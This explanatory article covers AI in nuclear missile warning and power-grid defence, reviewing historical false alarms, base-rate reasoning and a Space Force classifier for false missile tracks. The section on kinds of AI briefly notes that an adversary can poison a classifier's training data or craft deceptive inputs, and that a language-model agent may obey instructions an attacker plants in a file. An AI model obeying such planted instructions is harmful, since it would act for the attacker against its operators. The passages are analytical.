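# Use of AI in nuclear early warning and the defence of critical infrastructure

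## Missile warning, grid defence and the false-alarm problem

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to the people who decide how to respond. Critical-infrastructure defence means keeping power grids, water works and pipelines running while hackers try to break into the computers that control them. Governments and AI companies propose using artificial intelligence (AI) for both. In early warning, software would identify launches, filter out false alarms and perhaps detect preparations for an attack. In infrastructure, it would detect intruders, or find and fix the software flaws that let them in.

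Missile warning and grid defence are separate fields, but both involve detecting a very rare event among a mass of harmless activity, and in both the response to a false alarm can be a disaster. A leader who believes a false warning of attack may order a nuclear launch, and a grid operator who believes a false warning of intrusion may disconnect equipment needed to supply electricity. How far an alarm should be trusted depends on how rare the real event is as well as on how good the detector is, and much of the argument about AI in these systems depends on this point.

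### How a missile warning travels

Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented.

A ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, but the exhaust is hot enough to detect from orbit. The main US satellites that do this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System*, those in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth, carry one sensor that scans the globe continuously and another that can point at a chosen region and return to it quickly. Each satellite does some processing on board, then sends down both the events it detects and the raw data. An older series, the Defense Support Program, dated from 1970.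 Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two satellites in that series in September 2026 while it prepared a new generation.

Because a hot spot may not be a missile, software compares successive detections and joins those that could belong to one moving object into a track, which it uses to estimate the object's launch point, heading and landing point. Motors with different fuels and designs give off exhaust gases at different temperatures, and this "signature" can quickly identify a missile, according to The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). If two satellites view the same plume from different angles, the software can also locate it in three dimensions.

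The fullest public account of the next steps is an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that newer rules may have replaced it. STRATCOM divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from a background that includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States cares about. Most launches do not, and crews at Buckley, the Colorado base from which the satellites are run, see them routinely. Hayes cites a figure of between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

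Warning crews look for a second kind of evidence before they treat a launch as a confirmed attack on North America. Infrared sensors detect heat. Radars send out radio waves and time the echo, and they can track a warhead long after the engines have gone cold. The large radars used for this are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. The military calls the use of two kinds of evidence dual phenomenology. Something that causes a false alarm in one type of sensor should not cause one in the other. For example, sunlight glinting off a cloud returns no radar echo, and a piece of space debris has no exhaust plume. Stereo viewing by two satellites is a weaker check because both satellites respond to heat.

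All of this happens under time pressure. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent much of his career studying nuclear command, reconstructed the timetable himself, and it has no official standing.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and send the data to warning centres |
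| 4 | Warning crews report a first level of confidence: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, then chooses |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
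| 27–30 | The first warheads explode |

On this timetable, the president hears the first briefing before any radar can confirm the satellite warning. If confirmation arrives, the president is already weighing how to retaliate. Other estimates of the time for a decision are close to Blair's. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) gives about 15 minutes for an attack by intercontinental missiles, and *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) gives potentially less than 20. The deadline exists because the United States keeps the option of firing its own land-based missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them.

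Russia arranges the human check differently. According to Hruby and Miller, its system sends an automated warning straight to the leadership, while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake and should go no further.

Any such system has a threshold for how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. Lowering it raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags, while raising it increases the miss rate, the share of real events that it fails to flag. STRATCOM uses two thresholds. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, it follows a policy called "assured" warning, under which crews report as fast as they can and accept more false reports, because a soldier who takes cover for nothing has lost little. For an attack on the homeland, it requires "unambiguous" warning, though the instruction,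 as Hayes quotes it, also states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Hayes thinks the insistence on unambiguous information is often misleading, "if not delusional", because real information is usually so degraded.

Everything so far concerns tactical warning, the news that an attack has begun. Strategic warning is the news that an attack is being prepared. STRATCOM describes it as notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities, which might come minutes, hours, days or longer beforehand, probably from intelligence sources. The evidence includes troop movements, intercepted messages and satellite photographs of missile trucks leaving their garages. There is no plume or trajectory to detect, and no sensor using a different physical principle to confirm the warning, but there is usually more time. Hayes's reviewers complained that the instruction blurs the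 two ideas. The distinction matters because a strategic warning changes how people read the tactical warnings that follow it.

### Power grids and the machines that run them

A power company runs two kinds of computer network. The office network carries e-mail, billing and payroll, much like any other firm's. The other is part of the company's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment. In a grid, OT includes sensors that measure voltage and current in each substation, relays that open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when a line short-circuits, and small industrial computers that send measurements to a control centre and relay its commands to the equipment. Operators in the control centre monitor the whole system and can open or close breakers many kilometres away.

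Firewalls usually separate the two networks, but rarely completely. The billing department needs meter readings, engineers log in from home, and equipment makers ask for remote access to do maintenance. Intruders often get into the office network first, with a stolen password or a malicious attachment, and then look for one of these connections.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to gain access or control. Fixing one on an office computer takes an update and a restart, but both are awkward in operational technology (OT). Substation equipment stays in service for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped supporting the software. A relay that malfunctions after an update may fail to protect a transformer, so the utility has to test each update on the exact equipment it owns, then wait for a planned outage to install it. Some older devices have too little memory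 for security software, and an ordinary network scan can crash them. Several widely used control protocols date from a time when no outsider could reach the wires, so their basic form lets a device carry out any well-formed command without checking who sent it.

Switching the system off is no easier, because supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second. An office can unplug an infected server and work on paper for a day, but grid operators who cut off their control system can no longer monitor the grid, and operators who disconnect a substation as a precaution may cause the blackout the attacker wanted.

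### Three kinds of AI, and the case for them

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that nuclear operations have used programs built on hand-written if-then rules for decades. These programs are dependable in the situations their writers foresaw but often perform poorly in others. Current proposals involve software that learns its behaviour from data instead.

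A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories. Engineers give it many examples with the right answer attached (this track was a missile, that one was a forest fire), and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. Given a new track, it returns a score, and the engineers choose the score above which it raises an alarm. It is less reliable on inputs that resemble nothing in the training set, which is a problem for nuclear warning because there are few real examples to train on. Hruby and Miller expect that developers will have to fill the gaps with simulated launches, which are only as good as the physical model used to produce them. An adversary can also exploit a classifier by corrupting its training examples or crafting an input that it misclassifies.

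An anomaly detector builds a statistical model of normal behaviour, such as which computers in a substation communicate with each other and how often, and flags departures from it. Because it does not need examples of attacks, it can catch a method that nobody has used before. But unusual behaviour is not always hostile, and a storm, new equipment or an engineer working on a Sunday will set off the detector as readily as an intruder.

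A language-model agent is built on a model trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Surrounding software lets the model use tools. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. The agent can read program code, look for vulnerabilities and write repairs, or gather evidence about an alarm. Unlike the other two, it takes actions, and it can make many kinds of mistake. A single false alarm rate can't summarise them, because the agent may misread a log, make something up, or follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file.

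The general case for AI starts from the quantity of data. Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it on AI. A chapter of the commission's 2021 report, *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, warns that the number of sensors is growing so fast that the data threaten to overwhelm analysts, and calls for software to process everything before a human analyst looks at it. The commission applied this idea to nuclear warning in a footnote to another chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It wrote that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections". In the main text of that chapter, it urged the United States to declare publicly that only human beings can authorise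 the use of nuclear weapons.

Advocates also argue that automation saves time. If software does in seconds what takes a crew minutes, the president can have those minutes to decide. Horowitz and colleagues, who are wary of much else, accept that automation used well could give decision-makers more time in a crisis. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, went further before Congress in February 2020. According to Hruby and Miller, he wanted people to supervise automated missile detection rather than approve its results, so that they would not slow it down. Advocates cite fatigue too, because a program performs the same at any hour, unlike a watch officer on a shift where nothing has happened for years.

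Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past ones and spot odd readings that indicate a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors is attractive because equipment faults have caused several of the known nuclear false alarms. Agahi cautions that software able to recognise a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is an attack.

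It is hard to tell from outside how far any of this has gone. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported on workshops whose participants agreed that AI is already used in parts of the nuclear command system, mainly in early warning and signals processing. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The two accounts are compatible. The workshop speakers worried more about AI that feeds rapid decisions, when nobody has time to verify its output, than about AI whose output people have time to check. By that standard, tactical warning is the most worrying use of AI, although it is also where the promised speed is most appealing.

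### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose an alarm sounds. The question for a leader is how likely it is that an attack is really under way, and the answer comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

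The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the chance that a real attack happens and sets off the alarm, and the denominator is the chance of an alarm from any cause. P(attack) is the base rate, or how common real attacks are among everything the detector examines.

The following numbers are illustrative, since no government publishes its own. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million. The sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack on average, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. About 1 in 101 alarms would be real, so despite the low false-alarm rate, the chance that any particular alarm means an attack is about 1%. Engineers call this share the detector's precision.

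False-alarm rates in a grid are measured per message rather than per day. If a control network carries 10 million messages a day and its detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, operators get 1,000 false alarms a day. Unlike a missile-warning crew, they can usually investigate an alarm before acting on it, and real intrusions happen often enough for them to learn which alarms deserve attention.

Missile warning systems improve on the 1% by checking satellite alarms against radar. If the radar has the same error rates as the satellite and the two err independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 100 million days (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). Over the million days, the expected number of false joint alarms is 0.01, against one real attack, so when both sensors report an attack, it is real about 99% of the time. Requiring both sensors to detect an attack raises the miss rate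 only slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

That calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that one fault can fool both at once, perhaps in a computer that handles both data streams or in an update installed at both sites, and that it occurs on 1 day in 100,000. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. It is ten times rarer than either sensor's ordinary false alarm, but it would add ten false joint alarms to the million days that contain one real attack. The chance that a joint alarm is real would then fall from 99% to about 9%. Making each sensor a hundred times less prone to its own errors would leave the figure at about 9%, because the shared fault causes nearly all the false joint alarms.

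This matters for the plan to merge all sensors through one AI model. Hruby and Miller mention Pathfinder, a system for the North American air defence command, NORAD, that would combine military, commercial and government sensor data. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. NSCAI was right that combining evidence removes false detections, which is how 1% becomes 99%. But if both streams go into one model and leaders see only its verdict, the two checks share a component. A gap in the model's training, or an input that an adversary has crafted to deceive it, can defeat both. To keep the 99%, the model itself would have to produce a false verdict on no more than about 1 day in 100 million. Nobody can demonstrate that, because replaying old recordings at high speed and adding simulations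 tests the model only against disturbances that somebody has already recorded or thought of.

A merged model might still improve on the current system, in which satellite and radar reports already pass through shared computers and communication lines. How often those fail together is not public. The argument also does not count against using AI within each stream, since one classifier can clean up the infrared data and another the radar data while the two reports stay separate. Higgins makes similar recommendations: leaders should always be able to check an AI conclusion against independent sources, several models should train on different data, and the warning system should still work with the AI switched off. Training on different data is a weaker safeguard for missile warning than it looks. There are so few real launches of some missile types to learn from that two development teams may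 well rely on the same simulations, and their models would then tend to fail together.

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine's output has no effect until a person approves it. This review adds independent evidence only if the person sees the raw infrared and radar reports and has time to read them. A reviewer who sees only the model's output adds little, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, reduces the review's value further. Hruby and Miller doubt that a reviewer could notice an error, or work out an independent answer, in the minutes available.

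Strategic warning changes the estimated base rate, and that estimate can also be wrong. In a grave crisis, the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, and an alarm from the same single sensor would then be real about 91% of the time. Hruby and Miller describe a system that would make use of this. If satellites had already seen preparations at a launch site, the system could issue a warning on infrared detection alone, before radar confirmed it, which would give leaders several more minutes. But if an image-recognition program had mistaken some trucks for launch preparations, leaders would believe the chance of attack was 91% when it was actually 1%, and the radar result would still be minutes away.

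## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on live American warning screens. In June 1980 a faulty chip inserted false missile counts into routine messages, and in September 1983 Soviet satellites reported launches that had not happened. Whether AI could prevent such false alarms depends on where the fault arose, because software that analyses sensor data cannot correct a fault in equipment that handles the data later.

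American crews resolved doubtful warnings through a series of increasingly senior telephone conferences, described in Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon war room, a backup site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one as of October 1980.

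### November 1979: an exercise on the live screens

The alarm of 9 November 1979 led to a threat assessment conference. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm in a memo to President Jimmy Carter. Odom forwarded the memo to his White House superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

According to Brown, a test scenario entered the warning display at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters, and the computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no plumes and the radars had detected no missiles. Brown writes that the conference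 judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, and that the test data lasted three minutes.

The 1979 false alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, an account that *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning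 System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the congressional audit office, puts the cost of the separate test site built after the alarm at $16 million.

Accounts conflict over the military response. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown, who had reason to be reassuring, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes. According to the source notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on the memo that he should have heard of the mistake immediately, and a White House aide could not tell from the memo what had happened.

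Sources disagree on the date of the best-known story about these alarms. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to say that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's collection dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. On either date, officers at the command posts doubted the warning within minutes, but it was still reported to the White House as an attack.

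### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to confirm the lines were open. The filler had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A device called a multiplexer took the results from the analysis computers and put them into these messages. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos, so that 000 might become 002 or 200.

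At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed no missiles. The error arose after NORAD had completed its analysis, and NORAD had no display of the data it was transmitting. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to a declassified account held by the National Security Archive.

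Staff at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, they did so because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standard procedure, that conference also activated the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

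NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again to find the fault. The false warnings recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Investigators blamed the chip, though Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the failure in tests. NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, from the National Security Archive, also lists a smaller version of the fault on 28 May. Staff had recognised that one as an anomaly and taken no action.

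### September 1983: the Soviet satellites

There is no public Soviet record of the 1983 alarm comparable to the American memos and audits. The account comes largely from the recollections of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite warning centre, and from other people's retellings. UPI (2019) reports that the system indicated the launch of several Minutemen, the main American land-based missile, and attributes the alarm to sun glare on high clouds. Most retellings give the number of missiles as five. None gives a duration for the alarm that can be checked against a log.

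Accounts of what Petrov did also differ. According to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he did not pass the alert on. In other accounts, he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the popular version, in which only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles in retaliation.

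The World's version claims more than the evidence supports. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what the people with that authority would have done. An officer in his position could have withheld a warning from his superiors by staying silent, or telephoned them with advice they were free to reject. If the Soviet system of 1983 already sent automated warnings straight to the leadership, as Hruby and Miller say Russia's does, Petrov could not have withheld the alarm at all.

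### Where the faults arose

GAO's list of the threat assessment conferences that American officers called in 1979 and 1980 includes two less famous alarms. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, as Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that day. GAO attributes the report to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible paths for one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the conference ended five minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

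| Alarm | Origin | What reached the screens | Effect of a classifier on the sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Sensor | A decaying rocket body, reported as a missile | Could have caught it |
| November 1979 | Test procedure | A simulated mass attack | None |
| March 1980 | Uncertain flight path | Real missiles on a training flight | Little: they were missiles |
| June 1980 | Data link | Twos in place of zeros | None |
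| September 1983 | Sensor | Sunlight on clouds, reported as launches | Could have caught it or repeated it |

A trained classifier is most useful for alarms that begin in a sensor. The American satellites of 1980 already compared each hot spot with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, and crews then had to assess whatever resembled one. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, some called only because somebody had adjusted a sensor, and another 78 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. For the first half of 1980 they count 2,159 and 69. A good classifier could have prevented many of these conferences. It might also have recognised the October rocket body, since such objects re-enter often enough to provide training examples. According to a White House memo from the time, held by the National Security Archive, the radar's software should be able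 to tell decaying objects from missiles, though the cause of that alarm might never be certain.

It is harder to say whether a classifier would have prevented the 1983 false warning. A missile's plume climbs and moves across the ground, while a reflection stays with its cloud and fades as the angle of the sun changes. A classifier trained on years of labelled reflections would probably learn the difference. But the Soviet system was new, so its engineers had few recordings to train on. A classifier built in 1983 could easily have had no example of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, and it might have scored the reflections as launches. A modern system would have the same weakness in its first months with a new sensor.

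In November 1979 a classifier reading the satellite data would have correctly reported no missiles, as the satellites did, but the screens would still have shown an attack. If the classifier had received the test scenario as input, it would probably have confirmed the attack, because the people who write such scenarios try to make them realistic. In June 1980 even a perfect classifier would have sent its correct count of zero missiles through a multiplexer that might have changed it to 200.

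### Software that watches the warning system

An anomaly detector trained on NORAD's outgoing messages might have caught the 1979 and 1980 faults, but it could not have distinguished a broken chip from a real attack. The messages normally reported zero missiles, so a sudden report of 200 would have stood out. A report of a real mass attack would have stood out in the same way, because NORAD had never sent one and the detector would have been trained only on normal traffic.

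Disagreement between parts of the system is a better sign of a fault. Data from the satellites and the newest submarine-missile radars went directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. If NORAD's message reported 200 missiles and the direct lines reported none, one of them was wrong. A few lines of code, without machine learning, could have compared the two in November 1979 and June 1980. Until then, SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting them.

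Engineers also added programs at NORAD that traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input, and a screen that showed staff what they were sending. They changed the filler so that it no longer looked like an attack message, and added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents that the receiver recalculates on arrival. If the two numbers differ, the message was altered on the way. But the check misses errors made before the number is calculated, such as those from a faulty chip earlier in the process. It would not have stopped the false warning of November 1979 either, because the simulated attack data was well formed.

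After the error of 3 June, NORAD's programmers changed their software to recognise it automatically if it recurred. The error recurred on 6 June. According to the account held by the National Security Archive, the software did not immediately identify it. The programmers had seen the fault only a few times, and the numbers it produced varied at random.

A monitor that suppresses warnings could also suppress a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts even after the staff knew that the June data were false, and they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack after a burst of bad data. A monitor that had just classed NORAD's messages as faulty might likewise keep discarding them when the missiles were real. It would be safer for the monitor to report that the readings disagree and leave both on the screen.

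### Did human judgement save the day?

The official lesson of the American alarms was that people had corrected the machines' errors. Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

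People reached the right answer each time by checking a second source of data. In November 1979 and again in June 1980, officers compared NORAD's display with satellites and radars that showed no attack. Their judgement was good partly because they had direct lines from the sensors. If they had seen only NORAD's processed output, it is much less clear that they would have recognised that a realistic exercise was not an attack.

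Petrov's case is harder for advocates of automation, because he seems to have had less information. The argument is that a machine following its instructions would have passed the alarm up the chain of command, whereas Petrov questioned whether it made sense. The reasons usually given for his doubt are that a real first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

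All of these can be written as rules, and Bayes' rule can combine them. Suppose the daily chance of attack is still 1 in a million, as in the earlier illustration, but a new sensor gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100, and a handful of missiles is ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. The chance that the alarm is real then falls to about 1 in 100,000. Even in a crisis, with the daily chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, it would be only about 1%. A computer can do this calculation instantly, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and in 1983 nobody had a measured error rate for such a new system.

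The rules also work less well outside Petrov's case. A rule that treated small salvos as likely false alarms would not have caught the November 1979 error, because the display showed hundreds of missiles (1,400, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive). An enemy who knew of the rule could exploit it by opening with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. A lack of radar detections is also weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because Soviet radars would have shown nothing in the opening minutes of a real attack if they faced a delay like the one in Blair's American timetable.

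Thinking of the rule in the first place is difficult to automate. Petrov asked whether it made sense to start a war with five missiles. A programmer could have built that question into the software only by foreseeing that it would matter. But a different officer on the same shift might not have asked it. A procedure that depends on the right person being on duty is a poor safeguard, even if that person does better than the software.

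The historical record also cannot show how reliable such officers are. Few historians would have survived a nuclear war to study the false alarm that caused it, so the alarms available for study are the ones that ended well. There are also few of them. Even if officers misjudged one serious alarm in ten, they would still judge six in a row correctly about half the time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, says the American alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

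The record of false warnings is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD did not count the cases in which its computers and communications equipment generated false data, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of the May 1980 alarm for decades. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

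The crews have also never faced a real nuclear attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would have been right about all of these alarms, as would a program that always answered "false". The alarms therefore provide some evidence of how well people reject false warnings, but not of whether they would recognise a real one.

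## The US Space Force's machine-learning filter for false missile tracks

A classifier can help with alarms that begin in a sensor, and the US Space Force has paid for one called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the program, which examines tracks from the warning satellites and picks out those that are probably not missiles. Almost everything public about the filter comes from the company or the Space Force, but it includes some figures, which are not available for most military AI.

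The official account of the project is Sodders's *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, written for a Space Force press office. The idea for the filter came from Anita McCorvey, a civil servant whose team maintains the missile warning satellites' systems, and won a staff competition for ways to improve the force's equipment. The prize covered $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget, which is very small for a military space project.

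### How the filter works

The filter sits between the existing processing software and the operator's screen. That software still finds hot spots and joins them into tracks. The filter then uses dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, to assess in real time whether the track is real or false. The full list of features is not public.

No single feature reliably separates missiles from false tracks. Albon notes that the retired Defense Support Program satellites detected forest fires and volcanoes as well as missiles. A missile under power gains speed and climbs, while a fire or volcano stays in place. But software that joins two flare-ups along a fire front can produce a track that seems to move, and a missile seen for only a few seconds may not have climbed far. A trained classifier considers the features together, so the weight it gives an unusual speed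 depends on the altitude and the track's earlier movement.

According to Sodders, the Space Force's data logs informed the algorithms, and John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the company trains the system on real-world data. This is better than relying on simulated launches, but somebody still has to label each old track as real or false. If the labels are the crews' verdicts at the time, which neither source makes clear, the filter will learn the crews' mistakes along with their skill. A real launch that a crew dismissed would go into the training set as a false track. Any such launch in the test set would also be labelled false, so the filter would be counted as correct for rejecting it.

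The two accounts differ on what happens to a track that gets a low score. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events that operators see, which implies that the filter removes tracks from the screen. In Stengel's account, the system still shows the track but labels it as one that "doesn't seem like a real missile", and the operator decides. Operators can't correct the filter's mistakes if it hides tracks. They can if it only labels them, but they still have the same number of tracks to look at, and the labour saved depends on how quickly they come to dismiss the labelled ones.

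In either version, the filter can only remove or downgrade tracks, not create them, so the errors it introduces are missed missiles rather than false warnings of attack. People usually fear the opposite from AI in nuclear warning.

### What an 80% cut amounts to

The Space Force reported in 2023 that its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. It also reported that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real event. The table shows what this cut would do to the monthly workload if the monthly total and the false-alarm ratio describe the same set of tracks.

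| | Without the filter | With 80% of false tracks removed |
|---|---|---|
| False tracks per real event | 1,200 | 240 |
| Tracks to assess per month | 6,500 | about 1,300 |
| Tracks to assess per day | about 215 | about 43 |
| Share of tracks that are real | 0.08% | 0.4% |

With the filter, an operator would see a new track about every half-hour instead of every seven minutes, which would be a real relief on a long shift. But 240 out of every 241 remaining tracks would still be false, so a track that passes the filter would justify only a closer look. The number of false warnings that reach a president would fall by far less than 80%, because crews already reject nearly all of these tracks themselves.

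The published figures also fit badly with those in Hayes's study of STRATCOM's warning instruction, so the table is only a rough guide. At 1,200 false alarms per real event, 6,500 events a month would include only about five real ones, but Hayes cites between six and 20 missiles in a single uneventful shift. The Space Force may count a salvo as one event, or the ratio may refer to raw tracks and the 6,500 to those left after earlier checks.

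The value of the claim that the filter discarded no real event depends on how many real events the test included. If the test set had the same mix as daily operations, its 100,000 tracks contained only about 83 real events (100,000 ÷ 1,201). A filter that wrongly discards a share *p* of real events would keep all 83 with probability (1 − *p*)^83, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 3.5%. A perfect score on 83 real events therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a filter that discards about one real event in 28.

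The Space Force has not published the actual mix of real and false tracks. Developers often add extra examples of a rare class, and if half the tracks had been real, the upper limit on the miss rate would fall to 0.006%. The two limits differ by a factor of 600, yet a press release could describe either in the same words. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the figure used earlier for a single sensor, the filter would have to keep all of about 3,000 real events. Collecting that many at five a month would take more than 45 years.

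The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and that the developers did not adjust the filter after seeing the results. Ten missiles of one type, fired from one range, provide much less evidence than ten different missiles would. Developers can also get any classifier to zero misses on a known set of tracks by lowering the threshold until every real one passes. A proper test uses tracks the developers have never seen, but Sodders does not say whether the study did this.

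A miss rate of a few per cent could matter even in a large nuclear attack, because a classifier's errors are rarely random. If they were, a filter that missed 3.6% of missiles would still show about 96 out of 100. But a filter that mistakes one missile of a certain type for something harmless will probably make the same mistake with the next one, and an attacker may well fire many of the same type. The average miss rate is therefore less useful than the miss rate for the type that the filter handles worst, and nobody has published that figure either.

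### Did the filter enter service?

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would go into the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System's geosynchronous satellites and start work in 2025. Since then, neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced that crews are using the filter or that the project has ended. In April 2025, Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, announced the acceptance of a separate ground system for the same satellites, a set of mobile stations meant to keep working in a war.

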